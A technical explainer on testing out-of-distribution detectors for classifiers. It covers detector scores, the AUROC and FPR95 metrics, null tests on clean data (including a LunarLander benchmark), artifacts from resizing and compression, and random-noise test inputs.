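# Null and baseline inputs for testing out-of-distribution detectors

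## What an out-of-distribution detector does and how it is scored

An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector scores how much each input to a machine-learning model differs from in-distribution (ID) data, which come from the same source as the data used to fit the model or the detector. It flags an input when the score passes a threshold. Engineers add these detectors because an ordinary classifier cannot reject an input. It assigns probabilities that sum to 1 across a fixed list of classes, whatever the input is.

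*Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund, 2023) gives the example of a model trained to recognise certain skin lesions. In clinical use, the model may receive a photograph of a different skin condition, or of skin with no lesion. None of the model's possible answers is then correct, and a detector could hold the photograph back for a dermatologist to review.

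Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a public benchmark for these detectors, write the whole device in one line:

$$G(x)=\begin{cases}\text{OOD} & \text{if } S(x)\ge\lambda\\ \text{ID} & \text{if } S(x)<\lambda\end{cases}$$

Here $S$ is the score and $\lambda$ the threshold. Research papers mostly propose new versions of $S$. The threshold depends on how many false alarms the user will tolerate. Users usually set it from ID data alone, at the value where, say, 95% of ID inputs pass. In the formulas below, a high score always means anomalous, though many papers give high scores to normal inputs.

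### The detector families

A neural classifier turns the input $x$ into a feature vector $h$, the activations of its last hidden layer. A linear layer turns $h$ into one number per class, the logits $f_1,\dots,f_K$. The softmax function exponentiates the logits and scales the results to sum to 1, which gives the probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_K$. A detector can compute its score from the features, logits or probabilities without retraining the network. Confidence-based detectors use only the logits or probabilities, and feature-based detectors use the internal activations. The best-known detectors date from 2016 to 2022 and are still used as comparisons. For example, *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) includes ViM, and *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), an evaluation on plant diseases, includes maximum softmax probability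 and energy.

The **maximum softmax probability** detector uses the score $S(x)=-\max_k p_k$, so an input looks more anomalous when the classifier gives its top class a lower probability. The score comes from *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016). The paper warns against reading this probability as real confidence, because the exponential in the softmax turns a modest difference in logits into near certainty. The detector still works if OOD inputs tend to get lower top probabilities than ID inputs, even if both are high.

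**Energy.** Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, use

$$E(x)=-\log\sum_k e^{f_k(x)}.$$

Energy keeps the overall level of the logits, which softmax discards. With three classes, logits of (11, 3, 3) and (8, 0, 0) both give a top probability of 0.9993, but their energies are about −11 and −8. Liu and colleagues show a real pair of this kind, an ID photograph and a house number from another dataset, with top probabilities of 1.0 and 0.99 and energies of −11.19 and −7.11. They also argue that training pushes energy down on ID data, but adding the same constant to every logit leaves the training loss unchanged, so the loss does not fix the level of the energy. Whether ID data has lower energy therefore needs to be checked for each network.

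**Mahalanobis distance.** Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, compute the mean feature vector $\mu_c$ of each class and a single covariance matrix $\Sigma$ shared by all classes, then measure the distance to the closest class:

$$S(x)=\min_c\,(h-\mu_c)^\top\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(h-\mu_c).$$

The inverse covariance rescales each direction by how much the ID data vary along it. If the features are uncorrelated and have variance 9 in one direction and 1 in another, a displacement of 3 adds 1 to the score in the first direction and 9 in the second. Lee and colleagues reason that Gaussian classes with a shared covariance would produce exactly the softmax form of classifier, so the features of a softmax classifier might be Gaussian too. That is only a possibility, since a softmax classifier does not imply Gaussian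 features. They also perturb the input slightly and combine scores from several layers, with weights fitted on validation samples. Later comparisons often omit both steps, so two papers can report "Mahalanobis" results for different detectors. A variant, relative Mahalanobis distance, subtracts the distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all the training data.

**ViM.** The name is short for virtual-logit matching. Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *ViM*, start from what the logits throw away. In a network with 2,048 features and 1,000 classes, at least 1,048 independent directions of feature space have no effect on any logit, so a confidence-based detector cannot respond to anything that happens there. ViM first shifts the origin of the feature space so that the classifier's bias term vanishes. It then finds the principal subspace, the directions along which the training features are largest,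 and takes the part $r(x)$ of the feature vector that lies outside it. The length of this residual, times a constant $\alpha$, becomes the logit of an extra "OOD" class. The constant is the average top logit on training data divided by the average residual length, which puts the two on the same scale. The softmax probability of the extra class ranks inputs in the same order as

$$S(x)=\alpha\,\lVert r(x)\rVert-\log\sum_k e^{f_k(x)},$$

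which is the energy plus a scaled residual.

A **nearest-neighbour** detector makes no assumption about the shape of the data. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023, *In or Out?*) ran a version on ImageNet-1K, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Their version rescales every feature vector to length 1, measures the distance from the test input to every training image, and uses the 1,000th smallest distance as the score. Because of the rescaling, the detector cannot distinguish an input that produces unusually weak activations in a familiar direction from a normal one.

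**Likelihood under a density model.** The most direct approach is to estimate the probability density $p(x)$ of the ID data and use $S(x)=-\log p(x)$ as the score. *FEVER-OOD* (2024) defines the goal of OOD detection as finding inputs with low probability under the true, unknown density. Liu and colleagues turned to energy partly because earlier work had found density estimates from deep generative models unreliable for this purpose. Even a perfect estimate can give a misleading score. A standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions, the number of colour values in a 32-by-32-pixel image, has its highest density at the all-zero vector, where the log-density is about 1,536 higher than at a typical sample. The all-zero vector therefore gets the lowest OOD score of any input, although samples lie at a distance of about 55 from it and almost never land nearby.

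### AUROC and FPR95

The two most common metrics are AUROC and FPR95. AUROC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the hit rate against the false alarm rate as the threshold moves. It equals the probability that a random OOD input gets a more anomalous score than a random ID input, with ties counting half. Chance is 0.5 and perfect separation is 1. FPR95, the false positive rate at 95% true positive rate, is the share of OOD inputs wrongly accepted when the threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs, so lower is better.

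Suppose a detector gives five ID inputs the scores 1, 2, 3, 4 and 8, and five OOD inputs the scores 5, 6, 7, 9 and 10. There are 25 ways to pair an OOD input with an ID input. The OOD scores 5, 6 and 7 are each higher than four of the ID scores, while 9 and 10 are higher than all five. The OOD input therefore has the higher score in 4 + 4 + 4 + 5 + 5 = 22 pairs, and the AUROC is 22/25 = 0.88.

For FPR95, accepting four of the five ID inputs would reach only 80%, so the threshold must be just above 8 to accept all five. The OOD inputs at 5, 6 and 7 are then also accepted, so FPR95 is 3/5, or 60%. If the one ID input that scored 8 had scored 4 instead, the AUROC would be 1 and FPR95 would be zero.

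AUROC averages over all thresholds and FPR95 describes one, so they can disagree about which detector is better. When Liu and colleagues tested on texture photographs, energy had a better FPR95 than maximum softmax probability (53% against 59%) but a worse AUROC (0.85 against 0.89). Both measures depend only on the order of the scores, so changing the 10 in the example to 1,000 would affect neither. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues object to relying on order alone because a perfect AUROC guarantees only that some workable threshold exists, and the workable range may be too narrow to find in practice.

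There is also a trap in the name. "False positive" depends on which class counts as positive, and papers differ. The definition above treats ID inputs as positive. Others treat the anomalies as positive, fix the threshold so that it catches 95% of OOD inputs, and report the share of clean data that sets off a false alarm. The ten toy scores give very different results:

| Positive class | Where the threshold goes | What counts as an error | "FPR95" |
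|---|---|---|---|
| ID | just above 8, to accept all ID inputs | OOD inputs accepted (5, 6, 7) | 60% |
| OOD | at 5, to flag all OOD inputs | ID inputs flagged (8) | 20% |

AUROC is 0.88 whether ID or OOD counts as the positive class. Bitterwolf and colleagues and Liu and colleagues count ID as positive, while Zhang and colleagues count OOD as positive. Zhang and colleagues cite Hendrycks and Gimpel as precedent for their choice, but Humblot-Renaux and colleagues list the same paper as counting ID as positive. Hendrycks and Gimpel reported precision-recall figures both ways. Some papers don't state which class they count as positive.

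The choice of positive class affects how the threshold is set. If ID is positive, the threshold depends only on ID data and is the same for every OOD set. If OOD is positive, the threshold changes with each OOD set, so the detector gets a different threshold for blank images than for photographs of unfamiliar animals. A deployed system can't work this way, because the operator has to choose one threshold before knowing what will arrive. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues recommend tuning the threshold on ID data or on a separate validation set, then using it unchanged across all the test sets.

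### What counts as a shift

Researchers divide shifts from the ID data by what changes. A semantic shift introduces a class that is not among the classifier's labels, such as an apple shown to a model trained to recognise only animals and vehicles. A covariate shift keeps the class but changes its appearance, for example through blur, a new camera or a drawing style. Both shifts are structured, meaning the inputs are still organised like real data.

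Whether a detector should flag covariate shift depends partly on how OOD is defined. Zhang and colleagues count a blurry dog as still a dog, so it stays ID and flagging it is a mistake. But under their formal definition, a distribution is OOD when its mass falls in regions where the ID data have practically none, and severely blurred images would seem to qualify if no such blur occurs in the training data. The benchmark goes by the class label, but an operator whose classifier fails on blurred images might well prefer the density-based definition.

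Near-OOD inputs closely resemble the ID data, while far-OOD inputs clearly differ from it. For CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, Zhang and colleagues sort OOD inputs by content, counting photographs of other objects as near and digits, textures and scenes as far. ImageNet-1K has too many classes for this to work, so they sort its OOD inputs by how badly existing detectors do on them. This makes the ImageNet labels somewhat circular, because a finding that detectors struggle with near-OOD images partly restates how those images got the label. Inputs that are far in content can also be hard to detect. Bitterwolf and colleagues found detectors that did well on natural photographs but accepted plain black images as ID.

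### Why anyone tests with artificial inputs

ID data come from a source that the tester can sample again. OOD data are everything else, and there is no distribution to sample them from. Bitterwolf and colleagues argue that for many applications nobody can model future OOD inputs with a fixed probability distribution, and that such a distribution may not meaningfully exist. An AUROC of 0.95 therefore describes a detector's performance on one particular OOD set and does not estimate how often it will catch future OOD inputs. A test can, however, check a stated hypothesis, such as that the detector flags an image with no content.

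Natural photographs make it hard to tell what drove a detector's score, because they differ from the ID data in many ways at once. Test sets labelled OOD can also be contaminated with ID content. Bitterwolf and colleagues found ID objects in more than half of the images they sampled from two popular OOD sets. A baseline input is an artificial test input built by a known procedure. It largely avoids both problems because the tester knows what it keeps of the real data and what it destroys.

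The word "baseline" has two other meanings in related work. A baseline detector is a simple method that new detectors have to beat, and *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) treats maximum softmax probability as one. In feature attribution, which explains a prediction by measuring how much each part of the input contributed to it, a baseline is the reference input used for comparison, often a black image.

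The right response to a control input depends on why the tester chose it. Some inputs, such as fresh ID data, should not trigger the detector. If a tester splits fresh ID data at random and labels one half "OOD", the AUROC should be close to 0.5 in a sound evaluation. By the label-based definition, the blurry dog should not trigger the detector either.

A detector should flag random noise and blank frames, because they contain no object of any class. Black frames also occur in practice, when a camera is broken or covered. Missing these inputs is hard to excuse, but catching them is only weak evidence that a detector works, since one that measured only brightness would also catch a black frame.

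The remaining use is to isolate one property. Shuffling a photograph's pixels keeps every colour value but destroys their arrangement, so any difference in score between the photograph and its shuffled copy must come from the arrangement. The result of such a test is the difference in scores, and the detector is not necessarily right to flag the test input. For example, if a tester draws random feature vectors from a Gaussian with the ID class means $\mu_c$ and the shared covariance $\Sigma$, and feeds them straight into the Mahalanobis formula, their scores will look ordinary even if they share nothing else with real features, because the formula uses only $\mu_c$ and $\Sigma$.

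## Clean data as a null test

The simplest control is a null test, which uses only clean data. The tester labels part of the data anomalous and computes the AUROC as though the labels were true. If the two parts differ only in their labels, the AUROC should be 0.5. A result far from 0.5 means that the score depends on something other than anomaly, which may also be inflating the detector's results on real anomalies.

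The test is more useful when the false OOD label matches an incidental difference between the real benchmark's ID and OOD data. If the benchmark's anomalies all come late in a recording, the tester labels the late part of a clean recording as anomalous. If its OOD images were resized with a different routine, the tester applies that routine to some ID images and labels them OOD. Labelling a random half of the clean data checks little beyond the evaluation code.

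### How far chance can move the result

A finite sample rarely gives exactly 0.5. With $n$ clean inputs and $m$ falsely labelled ones, all independent and with no tied scores, the AUROC has a standard deviation under the null of

$$\mathrm{SD}=\sqrt{\frac{n+m+1}{12\,nm}}.$$

The AUROC is the average of $nm$ comparisons, each worth 1 if the falsely labelled input has the higher score and 0 otherwise. Each comparison is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so its variance is 1/4. Two comparisons that share an input are correlated. The shared input has the higher score in both with probability 1/3, the chance of being the highest of three, whereas independent comparisons would give 1/4. The covariance is therefore 1/12. Each comparison shares an input with $n+m-2$ others, so the sum of all the comparisons has variance $nm(n+m+1)/12$. Dividing by $(nm)^2$ and taking the square root gives the formula.

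Statisticians know this result from the Mann–Whitney test, which counts how often values in one sample exceed values in another. *Variance of the area under the nonparametric ROC curve* credits Bamber with showing in 1975 that the area under the ROC curve is the same statistic.

With 400 inputs in each set, the null AUROC has a standard deviation of about 0.020, so roughly 95% of null results fall between 0.46 and 0.54. With 20 in each set, the standard deviation is about 0.092 and the range is 0.32 to 0.68. An AUROC of 0.65 from 20 inputs per set is therefore unremarkable for a detector that can't distinguish the sets at all. Enlarging only one set helps little, since 20 inputs against 10,000 still give a standard deviation of 0.065. A tester can also estimate the spread without the formula by shuffling the labels a few thousand times and recomputing the AUROC each time.

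The assumption most likely to fail is independence. Successive sensor readings resemble each other, so each new one adds less information than an independent reading would. If the correlation between scores $k$ steps apart is $\rho^k$, then $T$ scores estimate an average about as precisely as $T(1-\rho)/(1+\rho)$ independent ones. With $\rho=0.95$, 334 timesteps are equivalent to about nine independent scores. Using 334 in the formula would then make the estimated chance spread several times too small, and an ordinary fluctuation could be mistaken for a real effect.

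### A null test on a moon lander

In *OOD-RL-Bench*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) built a null test into a benchmark for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to control something by trial and error. They demonstrate it on LunarLander, a simulated landing task whose state has eight numbers: the lander's position, velocity, tilt and rate of turn, and two flags that record whether each leg touches the ground. At each step the controller fires one of three engines or none. The controller was already good at the task, and they did not retrain it on any faulty data.

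They fitted eight detectors on 30 clean runs:

- Mahalanobis distance, here computed on trajectory data instead of a classifier's features.
- Time-series features, which summarise a rolling window with statistics such as slopes and variances.
- PEDM, a probabilistic ensemble dynamics model, which predicts the next state from the current state and action. The score is the smallest error among many sampled predictions.
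- An autoencoder, which compresses and rebuilds its input and scores the rebuilding error.
- Ensemble disagreement, the variance among several predictors of the next state.
- CUSUM, a running sum of deviations from a clean reference value.
- A kernel density estimate, which gives high scores to regions where clean data are sparse.
- Lyapunov divergence, which measures how quickly a stretch of trajectory and its nearest clean neighbour move apart.

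Each run lasts up to 500 steps, and every fault starts at step 166. For the null test, Mittag and colleagues scored clean runs but labelled every step from 166 onwards as anomalous. The table shows the results, averaged over 20 runs, beside each detector's average on real faults. The real-fault averages come from a fairer comparison, which the next paragraphs explain.

| Detector | AUROC on clean runs with the false label | Average matched-time AUROC on nine faults |
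|---|---|---|
| Lyapunov divergence | 0.812 | 0.539 |
| PEDM | 0.66–0.68 | 0.874 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 0.66–0.68 | 0.720 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.66–0.68 | 0.649 |
| Time-series features | 0.642 | 0.839 |
| CUSUM | 0.637 | 0.495 |
| Autoencoder | 0.457 | 0.705 |
| Kernel density | 0.376 | 0.730 |

Only the autoencoder passes. For the other seven detectors, the 95% confidence interval excludes 0.5. Six give higher scores later in a clean run, and the kernel density detector gives lower ones. A likely reason is that a landing has phases, and a lander on the ground produces different readings from one in flight. CUSUM also gives low scores in the early steps because its running sum starts near zero and has had little time to grow. The test would have missed these effects if the false label had gone to random timesteps instead of late ones.

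The spread between runs also shows that correlated timesteps carry much less information than independent ones. If the steps were independent, the formula would give a standard deviation of 0.027 for 166 steps against 334. The actual standard deviations between runs range from 0.12 to 0.26, which the formula would give for about 6 to 27 independent inputs instead of 500. Some of that spread may come from real differences between runs in how strongly the scores drift. Either way, the run is the right unit for error bars, so Mittag and colleagues compute their confidence intervals by resampling whole runs.

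Real time-series benchmarks have the same weakness. *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed* (2020) notes that many anomalies in a set of Yahoo recordings lie near the end, perhaps because many real systems run until they fail and leave no later data. An algorithm that always flags the last point therefore has an excellent chance of being right. Falsely labeling a point near the end of clean recordings as an anomaly would expose any detector that benefits from this, because it would score well with no anomaly to find.

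### Comparing scores from the same timesteps

The usual AUROC for a faulty run compares scores after the fault begins with scores before it, so any drift over time counts as detection. A matched-time comparison still takes the anomalous scores from after step 166, but takes the clean scores from the same timesteps of a clean run with the same random seed. Lyapunov divergence and PEDM have similar raw averages, 0.901 and 0.935, but in the matched-time comparison Lyapunov divergence falls to 0.539, close to chance, while PEDM falls only to 0.874.

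Mittag and colleagues also define a simpler correction, which subtracts the null result from the raw one:

$$\mathrm{AUROC}_{\mathrm{adj}}=\min\bigl(1,\ \max(0,\ \mathrm{AUROC}_{\mathrm{raw}}-\mathrm{AUROC}_{\mathrm{null}}+0.5)\bigr).$$

They offer it as a diagnostic for drift, not as a replacement for AUROC. They are right to be cautious, because adding and subtracting AUROCs can give misleading results. Applied to the averages, the formula gives Lyapunov divergence 0.589, near its matched-time figure, but it gives PEDM about 0.76, well below its matched-time figure of 0.874. A detector with a null result of 0.675 could separate every faulty step from every clean one and still get only 0.825. The formula would also raise the kernel density detector's result by 0.124 because its score drifts in the wrong direction.

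Matched-time comparison avoids this arithmetic. If there is no fault and the simulator is deterministic, the two sets of scores are identical and the AUROC is exactly 0.5. However, the comparison controls only for time. Five of the nine faults alter a stored recording, so the clean run is the same run before alteration. The other four act on the live simulation, where the controller's response can send the lander somewhere quite different. The scores then reflect both the fault and those consequences.

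The best detector for each fault did as follows:

| Fault | What changes after step 166 | Best detector | Matched-time AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian state noise | random noise on every reading | time-series features | 0.999 |
| Feature dropout | readings randomly set to zero | time-series features | 0.998 |
| Correlation break | the values of some readings shuffled across time | time-series features | 0.999 |
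| Regime switch | all readings shifted and more variable | kernel density | 0.997 |
| Observation delay | each state replaced by one from up to 10 steps earlier | PEDM | 0.697 |
| Stuck actuator | the same engine command repeated | kernel density | 0.919 |
| Dynamics scaling | every change of state enlarged | PEDM | 0.927 |
| Action-conditioned dynamics | changes enlarged only when the main engine fires | PEDM | 0.636 |
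| Gradual drift | the enlargement phased in over 200 steps | PEDM | 0.869 |

A correlation break shuffles a reading over time, which keeps every value but destroys their order and the reading's correlation with the other readings. A detector that summarises short windows catches this almost perfectly. Observation delay is harder to detect because a delayed state is a real state that the lander occupied a moment earlier. It looks normal to any detector that judges states one at a time, and even the best detector does only moderately well. To catch 95% of the delayed steps, PEDM would also have to flag about 85% of the clean ones.

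In the stuck actuator test, the kernel density detector responds to the unusual places that the lander reaches after the fault. It never compares the command with what the engine did, so the result of 0.919 measures how visible the fault's consequences are.

A good AUROC also does not guarantee a timely alarm. PEDM has the best overall AUROC, but it takes an average of 272 steps out of a possible 334 to raise an alarm. Its alarm threshold is the highest score on held-out clean data, and many anomalous scores exceed their clean counterparts without reaching that level. It never raised an alarm on action-conditioned dynamics. These figures come from one environment and one controller, so the ranking of detectors may well change elsewhere. The drift problem is likely to be more general, since many tasks have a beginning, a middle and an end.

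### Held-out data against the fitting data

To test for overfitting, the tester scores the data used to fit the detector and fresh data from the same source, then falsely labels the fresh data anomalous. An AUROC above 0.5 means that the detector tends to give the fresh data higher anomaly scores than the data it was fitted to.

A nearest-neighbour detector is the extreme case. Each image used to fit the detector is its own nearest neighbour, at distance zero, while a fresh image is always some distance away, so the AUROC is 1. Tack, Mo and colleagues (2020) met this problem when they plotted similarities for training and test images in *CSI*, a method that trains a network to distinguish images from altered copies of themselves. They used the second-nearest neighbour for the training images instead, and the ID test images then showed a similar pattern to the training images, as they should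 with a sound detector. The version that Bitterwolf and colleagues used, with the 1,000th nearest neighbour, hardly suffers from this problem, because an image's match with itself takes up only one of the thousand places.

Mahalanobis distance can fail less obviously. Suppose the feature vectors are exactly Gaussian with 512 dimensions, and a tester estimates the mean and covariance from 5,000 of them. Those 5,000 vectors have an average squared distance of about 512, but fresh vectors from the same Gaussian average about 571, because the estimated covariance partly reflects noise in the fitting sample. The standard deviation within each group is only 30 to 38, so the null AUROC is about 0.89 even though the data contain no anomalies. With 50,000 fitting vectors, it drops to about 0.55.

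An OOD benchmark that used the fitting data as its ID side would add this gap to every result. Using separate ID data for fitting and evaluation avoids this. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection by Combining Existing Post-hoc Methods* (2024) describes the usual split of ID data into one set for building the score and another for evaluating it. Because its method has to choose among combinations of detectors, the paper further splits the evaluation set into parts for calibration, selection and the final test.

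Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, followed the same rule in a study of detectors that compare whole datasets. They fitted their methods on training data, then tested for shift between separate validation and test sets. They included a case with no shift to measure false alarms, and repeated the experiments over five random splits. At their significance level of 0.05, a sound method should raise an alarm in about 5% of comparisons with no shift.

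Random splitting matters because a dataset's official training and test sets can differ in distribution. Rabanser and colleagues found that shift tests detect a difference between the official training and test sets of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. A detector fitted on one and tested on the other could therefore fail the null test without overfitting. To tell the two causes apart, the tester can pool the official sets, split them at random and repeat the test. If the detector then passes, the official split caused the failure.

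One of their methods can also check the data without an OOD detector. It trains a classifier on half of each dataset to tell the two apart, then measures its accuracy on the other halves. If both datasets are random samples of the same clean data, the accuracy should be no better than chance.

### Resizing and compression

ID and OOD test images usually come from different collections, with different sizes and file formats, and software has to convert them for the network. If the conversion leaves traces only in the OOD images, a detector can get a high AUROC from those traces alone. A null test for this problem puts ID images through the OOD set's conversion, labels the converted copies anomalous, and checks whether the detector separates them from unconverted ID images.

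The best-known case involves two popular OOD sets for CIFAR-10, made by shrinking photographs from ImageNet and from LSUN, a collection of scenes. Tack and colleagues noticed that a faulty resizing step had left artificial noise in the released images. To show how much this mattered, they built a detector with no neural network. It adds up the squared differences between neighbouring pixel values,

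$$\mathrm{TV}(x)=\sum_{(i,j)\ \text{neighbours}}(x_i-x_j)^2,$$

and uses as its score the gap between this total and its average over the training images. The formula has no information about objects or scenes. It still reached an AUROC of 0.957 on the resized LSUN set and 0.905 on the resized ImageNet set. Tack and colleagues then made new versions of both sets with a sound resizing routine, and the same formula scored 0.441 and 0.528.

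Learned detectors lost ground too, by very different amounts:

| Detector, with CIFAR-10 as ID | LSUN, original → fixed | ImageNet, original → fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel smoothness | 0.957 → 0.441 | 0.905 → 0.528 |
| Rotation prediction, trained without class labels | 0.892 → 0.777 | 0.905 → 0.832 |
| CSI, trained without class labels | 0.975 → 0.903 | 0.976 → 0.933 |
| Maximum softmax probability, ordinary classifier | 0.907 → 0.875 | 0.883 → 0.874 |

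The rotation detector, which scores images by how well a network predicts their orientation, lost more than eleven points on LSUN, while the detector based on the ordinary classifier's confidence lost about three. Part of each drop may come from the change of images, because Tack and colleagues also drew new photographs for the fixed sets and removed some ImageNet classes that overlap with CIFAR-10.

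*Out of Distribution Detection via Neural Network Anchoring* (2022) compares detectors on the same 10,000 LSUN test images resized in several ways. Nearest-neighbour resizing keeps one original pixel for each new one, which leaves jagged edges, while bilinear resizing blends neighbouring pixels. With CIFAR-10 as ID, a feature-based detector that checks products of activations, known as Gram matrices, wrongly accepted 1.8% of the jagged images at the FPR95 threshold but 46.2% of the blended ones. The energy detector's rate rose only from 28.6% to 34.5%. The Gram-matrix detector therefore looked far better than energy on the jagged images and clearly worse on the blended ones, even though the photographs were the same.

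Those experiments reprocess the OOD images, which is the practical option for CIFAR-10. Its images come only at 32 by 32 pixels, so a tester can't shrink them from large originals the way LSUN photographs were shrunk. If full-size ID images exist, a tester can run the null test directly.

Detectors of AI-generated images face the same difficulty. *BIAS-ID* (2026) measures how compression and resizing change these detectors' scores. It compares one set of full-size real photographs with resized copies. Three detectors gave the originals higher scores than the copies, rating them as more like generated images.

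Compression can be harder to neutralise than resizing. *Fake or JPEG?* (2024) notes that recompressing a JPEG image changes it again, so a fair test has to match the images' whole processing history. When the paper restricted all its training images to similar compression quality, its detectors became slightly better at recognising images from other generators, so the compression clue had evidently not been helping them there.

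*How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?* (2026) found an absurd result with the same cause. One detector's AUROC rose by 0.022 when the images were heavily compressed, which would imply that losing detail makes detection easier. Saving every image at the same high JPEG quality beforehand halved the rise. Nearly all the rest came from one image generator whose low-resolution images react oddly to compression.

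A detector that fails a processing test isn't always faulty, since some operators want covariate shift flagged. But a benchmark can show that the detector recognises new content only if the ID and OOD images were processed in the same way.

### Random scores pass too

A detector that assigns scores at random passes every test described above. As Hendrycks and Gimpel note, random scores give an AUROC of 0.5 on real anomalies, and they also give 0.5 on clean data, however the tester assigns the false label. A detector that gives every input the same score also passes, because AUROC counts each tie as half.

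The two sets of scores can also differ even when the detector passes. Grendár (2025), in *Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney Test of No Group Discrimination*, argues that the Mann–Whitney test checks whether the AUROC is 0.5, which is a narrower claim than that two distributions are equal. The distinction hardly matters for a random split of clean data, since both halves come from the same distribution, but it can matter for reprocessed images. Suppose ID scores follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and recompressing the images doubles the standard deviation without moving the mean. The AUROC is still 0.5, but a threshold that flags 5% of the original images flags 21% of the recompressed ones. The tester should therefore check the false alarm rate at the working threshold as well as the AUROC.

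Some evaluations of time-series detectors use random scores as a minimum baseline. *Evaluation Strategy of Time-series Anomaly Detection with Decay Function* (2023) reports the average result of five sets of uniformly random scores beside the results of real detectors. *A Problem-Oriented Taxonomy of Evaluation Metrics for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2025) applies the same idea to metrics, requiring a good metric to score real detectors well above random predictions.

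The null test therefore needs a companion test on data with a real anomaly, preferably one of adjustable severity. Mittag and colleagues ran such a test on PEDM using the dynamics-scaling fault. The matched-time AUROC was 0.608 at a severity of 0.10 and rose at every step to 0.927 at a severity of 0.80. Random scores would have given an AUROC near 0.5 at every severity.

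## Independent random noise

Random noise is one of the oldest artificial anomalies used to test detectors. The tester draws each pixel value independently from one fixed distribution, so a pixel's colour gives no information about its neighbour's, and the image shows no object. Hendrycks and Gimpel tested their classifiers on noise in their paper on maximum softmax probability. Their handwritten-digit classifier gave Gaussian noise an average top probability of 91%.

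### Three recipes

The 3,072 numbers in a 32-by-32 colour image usually run from 0 (dark) to 1 (full brightness). Testers commonly draw them in one of three ways:

- Uniform noise draws each number from the range 0 to 1, with every value equally likely.
- Gaussian noise draws each number from a bell curve. Some draws fall outside the range, and the tester has to decide what to do with them.
- Rademacher noise sets each number to −1 or 1 with equal probability. On the usual image scale, the two values become 0 and 1.

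Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, gave exact settings for the first two kinds of noise, which several later papers copied. They made 10,000 images of each kind. For the Gaussian images, they drew values with mean 0.5 and variance 1 and clipped them to the range [0, 1]. Miao, Zheng and colleagues (2024) tested with Rademacher noise in *Long-Tailed Out-of-Distribution Detection via Normalized Outlier Distribution Adaptation*.

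Clipping changes the Gaussian a great deal. The image range covers only half a standard deviation on either side of the mean, so a draw falls below 0 with probability 0.309 and above 1 with the same probability. About 62% of the numbers therefore end up at exactly 0 or 1. In about 23% of the pixels, all three colour values are at an extreme, which leaves only eight possible colours, such as pure red, white or black. To find the standard deviation, add the contribution of the clipped values, which all lie 0.5 from the mean, to that of the rest:

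$$0.617\times 0.5^2+\int_{-0.5}^{0.5}z^2\varphi(z)\,dz\approx 0.154+0.031=0.185,$$

where $\varphi$ is the standard Gaussian density. The square root is 0.430.

| Noise, on the scale from 0 to 1 | Share of values at exactly 0 or 1 | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | practically none | 0.289 |
| Gaussian, mean 0.5 and variance 1, clipped | 62% | 0.430 |
| Rademacher, rescaled | 100% | 0.500 |

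Clipped Gaussian noise is therefore closer to a series of coin tosses than to a bell curve.

### "Gaussian noise" names several different inputs

Few papers specify the noise as fully as Liang and colleagues do. Hendrycks and Gimpel call theirs "random normal noise", and Miao and colleagues sample theirs from an isotropic Gaussian, which has the same variance in every direction. Neither description gives the mean, the variance or how values outside the image range are handled. If the mean were 0 instead of 0.5, clipping would turn half the values black, and the average brightness would fall from 0.5 to about 0.32.

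In *Identifying Untrustworthy Predictions in Neural Networks by Geometric Gradient Analysis*, Schwinn, Nguyen and colleagues (2021) write that they drew their "Gaussian noise" from a uniform distribution with unit variance. This is probably a slip, since they cite earlier noise tests as their model. Uniform noise with unit variance would be a different input, with a range about 3.46 wide, so most of its values would lie outside the image range.

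Preprocessing adds another ambiguity, because noise can be generated before or after it. Many networks expect images that have been normalized by subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation. If these are 0.5 and 0.25, uniform noise reaches the network with a standard deviation of 1.15, clipped Gaussian noise with 1.72, and Rademacher noise on the 0-to-1 scale with 2. If the tester instead generates Rademacher values of −1 and 1 after normalization, their standard deviation is 1, now the smallest of the three rather than the largest. Without clipping, Gaussian noise with mean 0.5 and variance 1 would reach the network with a standard deviation of 4, and many of its values could not occur in any image file.

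Halving a noise image's width and height by averaging each 2×2 block of pixels also halves the noise's standard deviation. A usable description of the noise therefore includes its distribution, any clipping, the resolution at which it was drawn, and whether it was drawn before or after preprocessing.

These details can change the result. On the same digit classifier, Hendrycks and Gimpel report an AUROC of 0.99 for uniform noise and 0.90 for Gaussian noise.

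### Ten thousand images, almost one test point

A set of 10,000 noise images looks like a large sample. For many purposes it behaves more like a single image, because averages over many independent numbers hardly vary. The mean brightness of a uniform noise image has a standard deviation of

$$\frac{0.289}{\sqrt{3072}}\approx 0.005.$$

Nearly every noise image in the set has a mean brightness between 0.49 and 0.51. At 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for larger classifiers, the standard deviation of mean brightness across images falls below 0.001. Photographs vary much more in brightness, from night scenes to snowfields.

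If each image is a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions, two uniform noise images lie about 22.6 apart, which is far given that opposite corners of the space are 55.4 apart. But the distance is nearly the same for almost every pair, with a standard deviation of about 0.24. Any quantity that pools many pixels is nearly constant in this way, even though the individual pixels differ.

The effect extends to any score that changes smoothly. Suppose moving an image by a distance of 1 can change a detector's score by at most $L$. The Poincaré inequality then limits the score's standard deviation over uniform noise to $L/\pi$, or about $0.32L$, however many pixels the image has. Over all possible images, the same score could vary by up to about $55L$. Trained networks can be very sensitive to small changes, so $L$ may be large and the limit may be loose. The limit explains why noise scores tend to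 bunch together, but doesn't guarantee that they will in a particular network.

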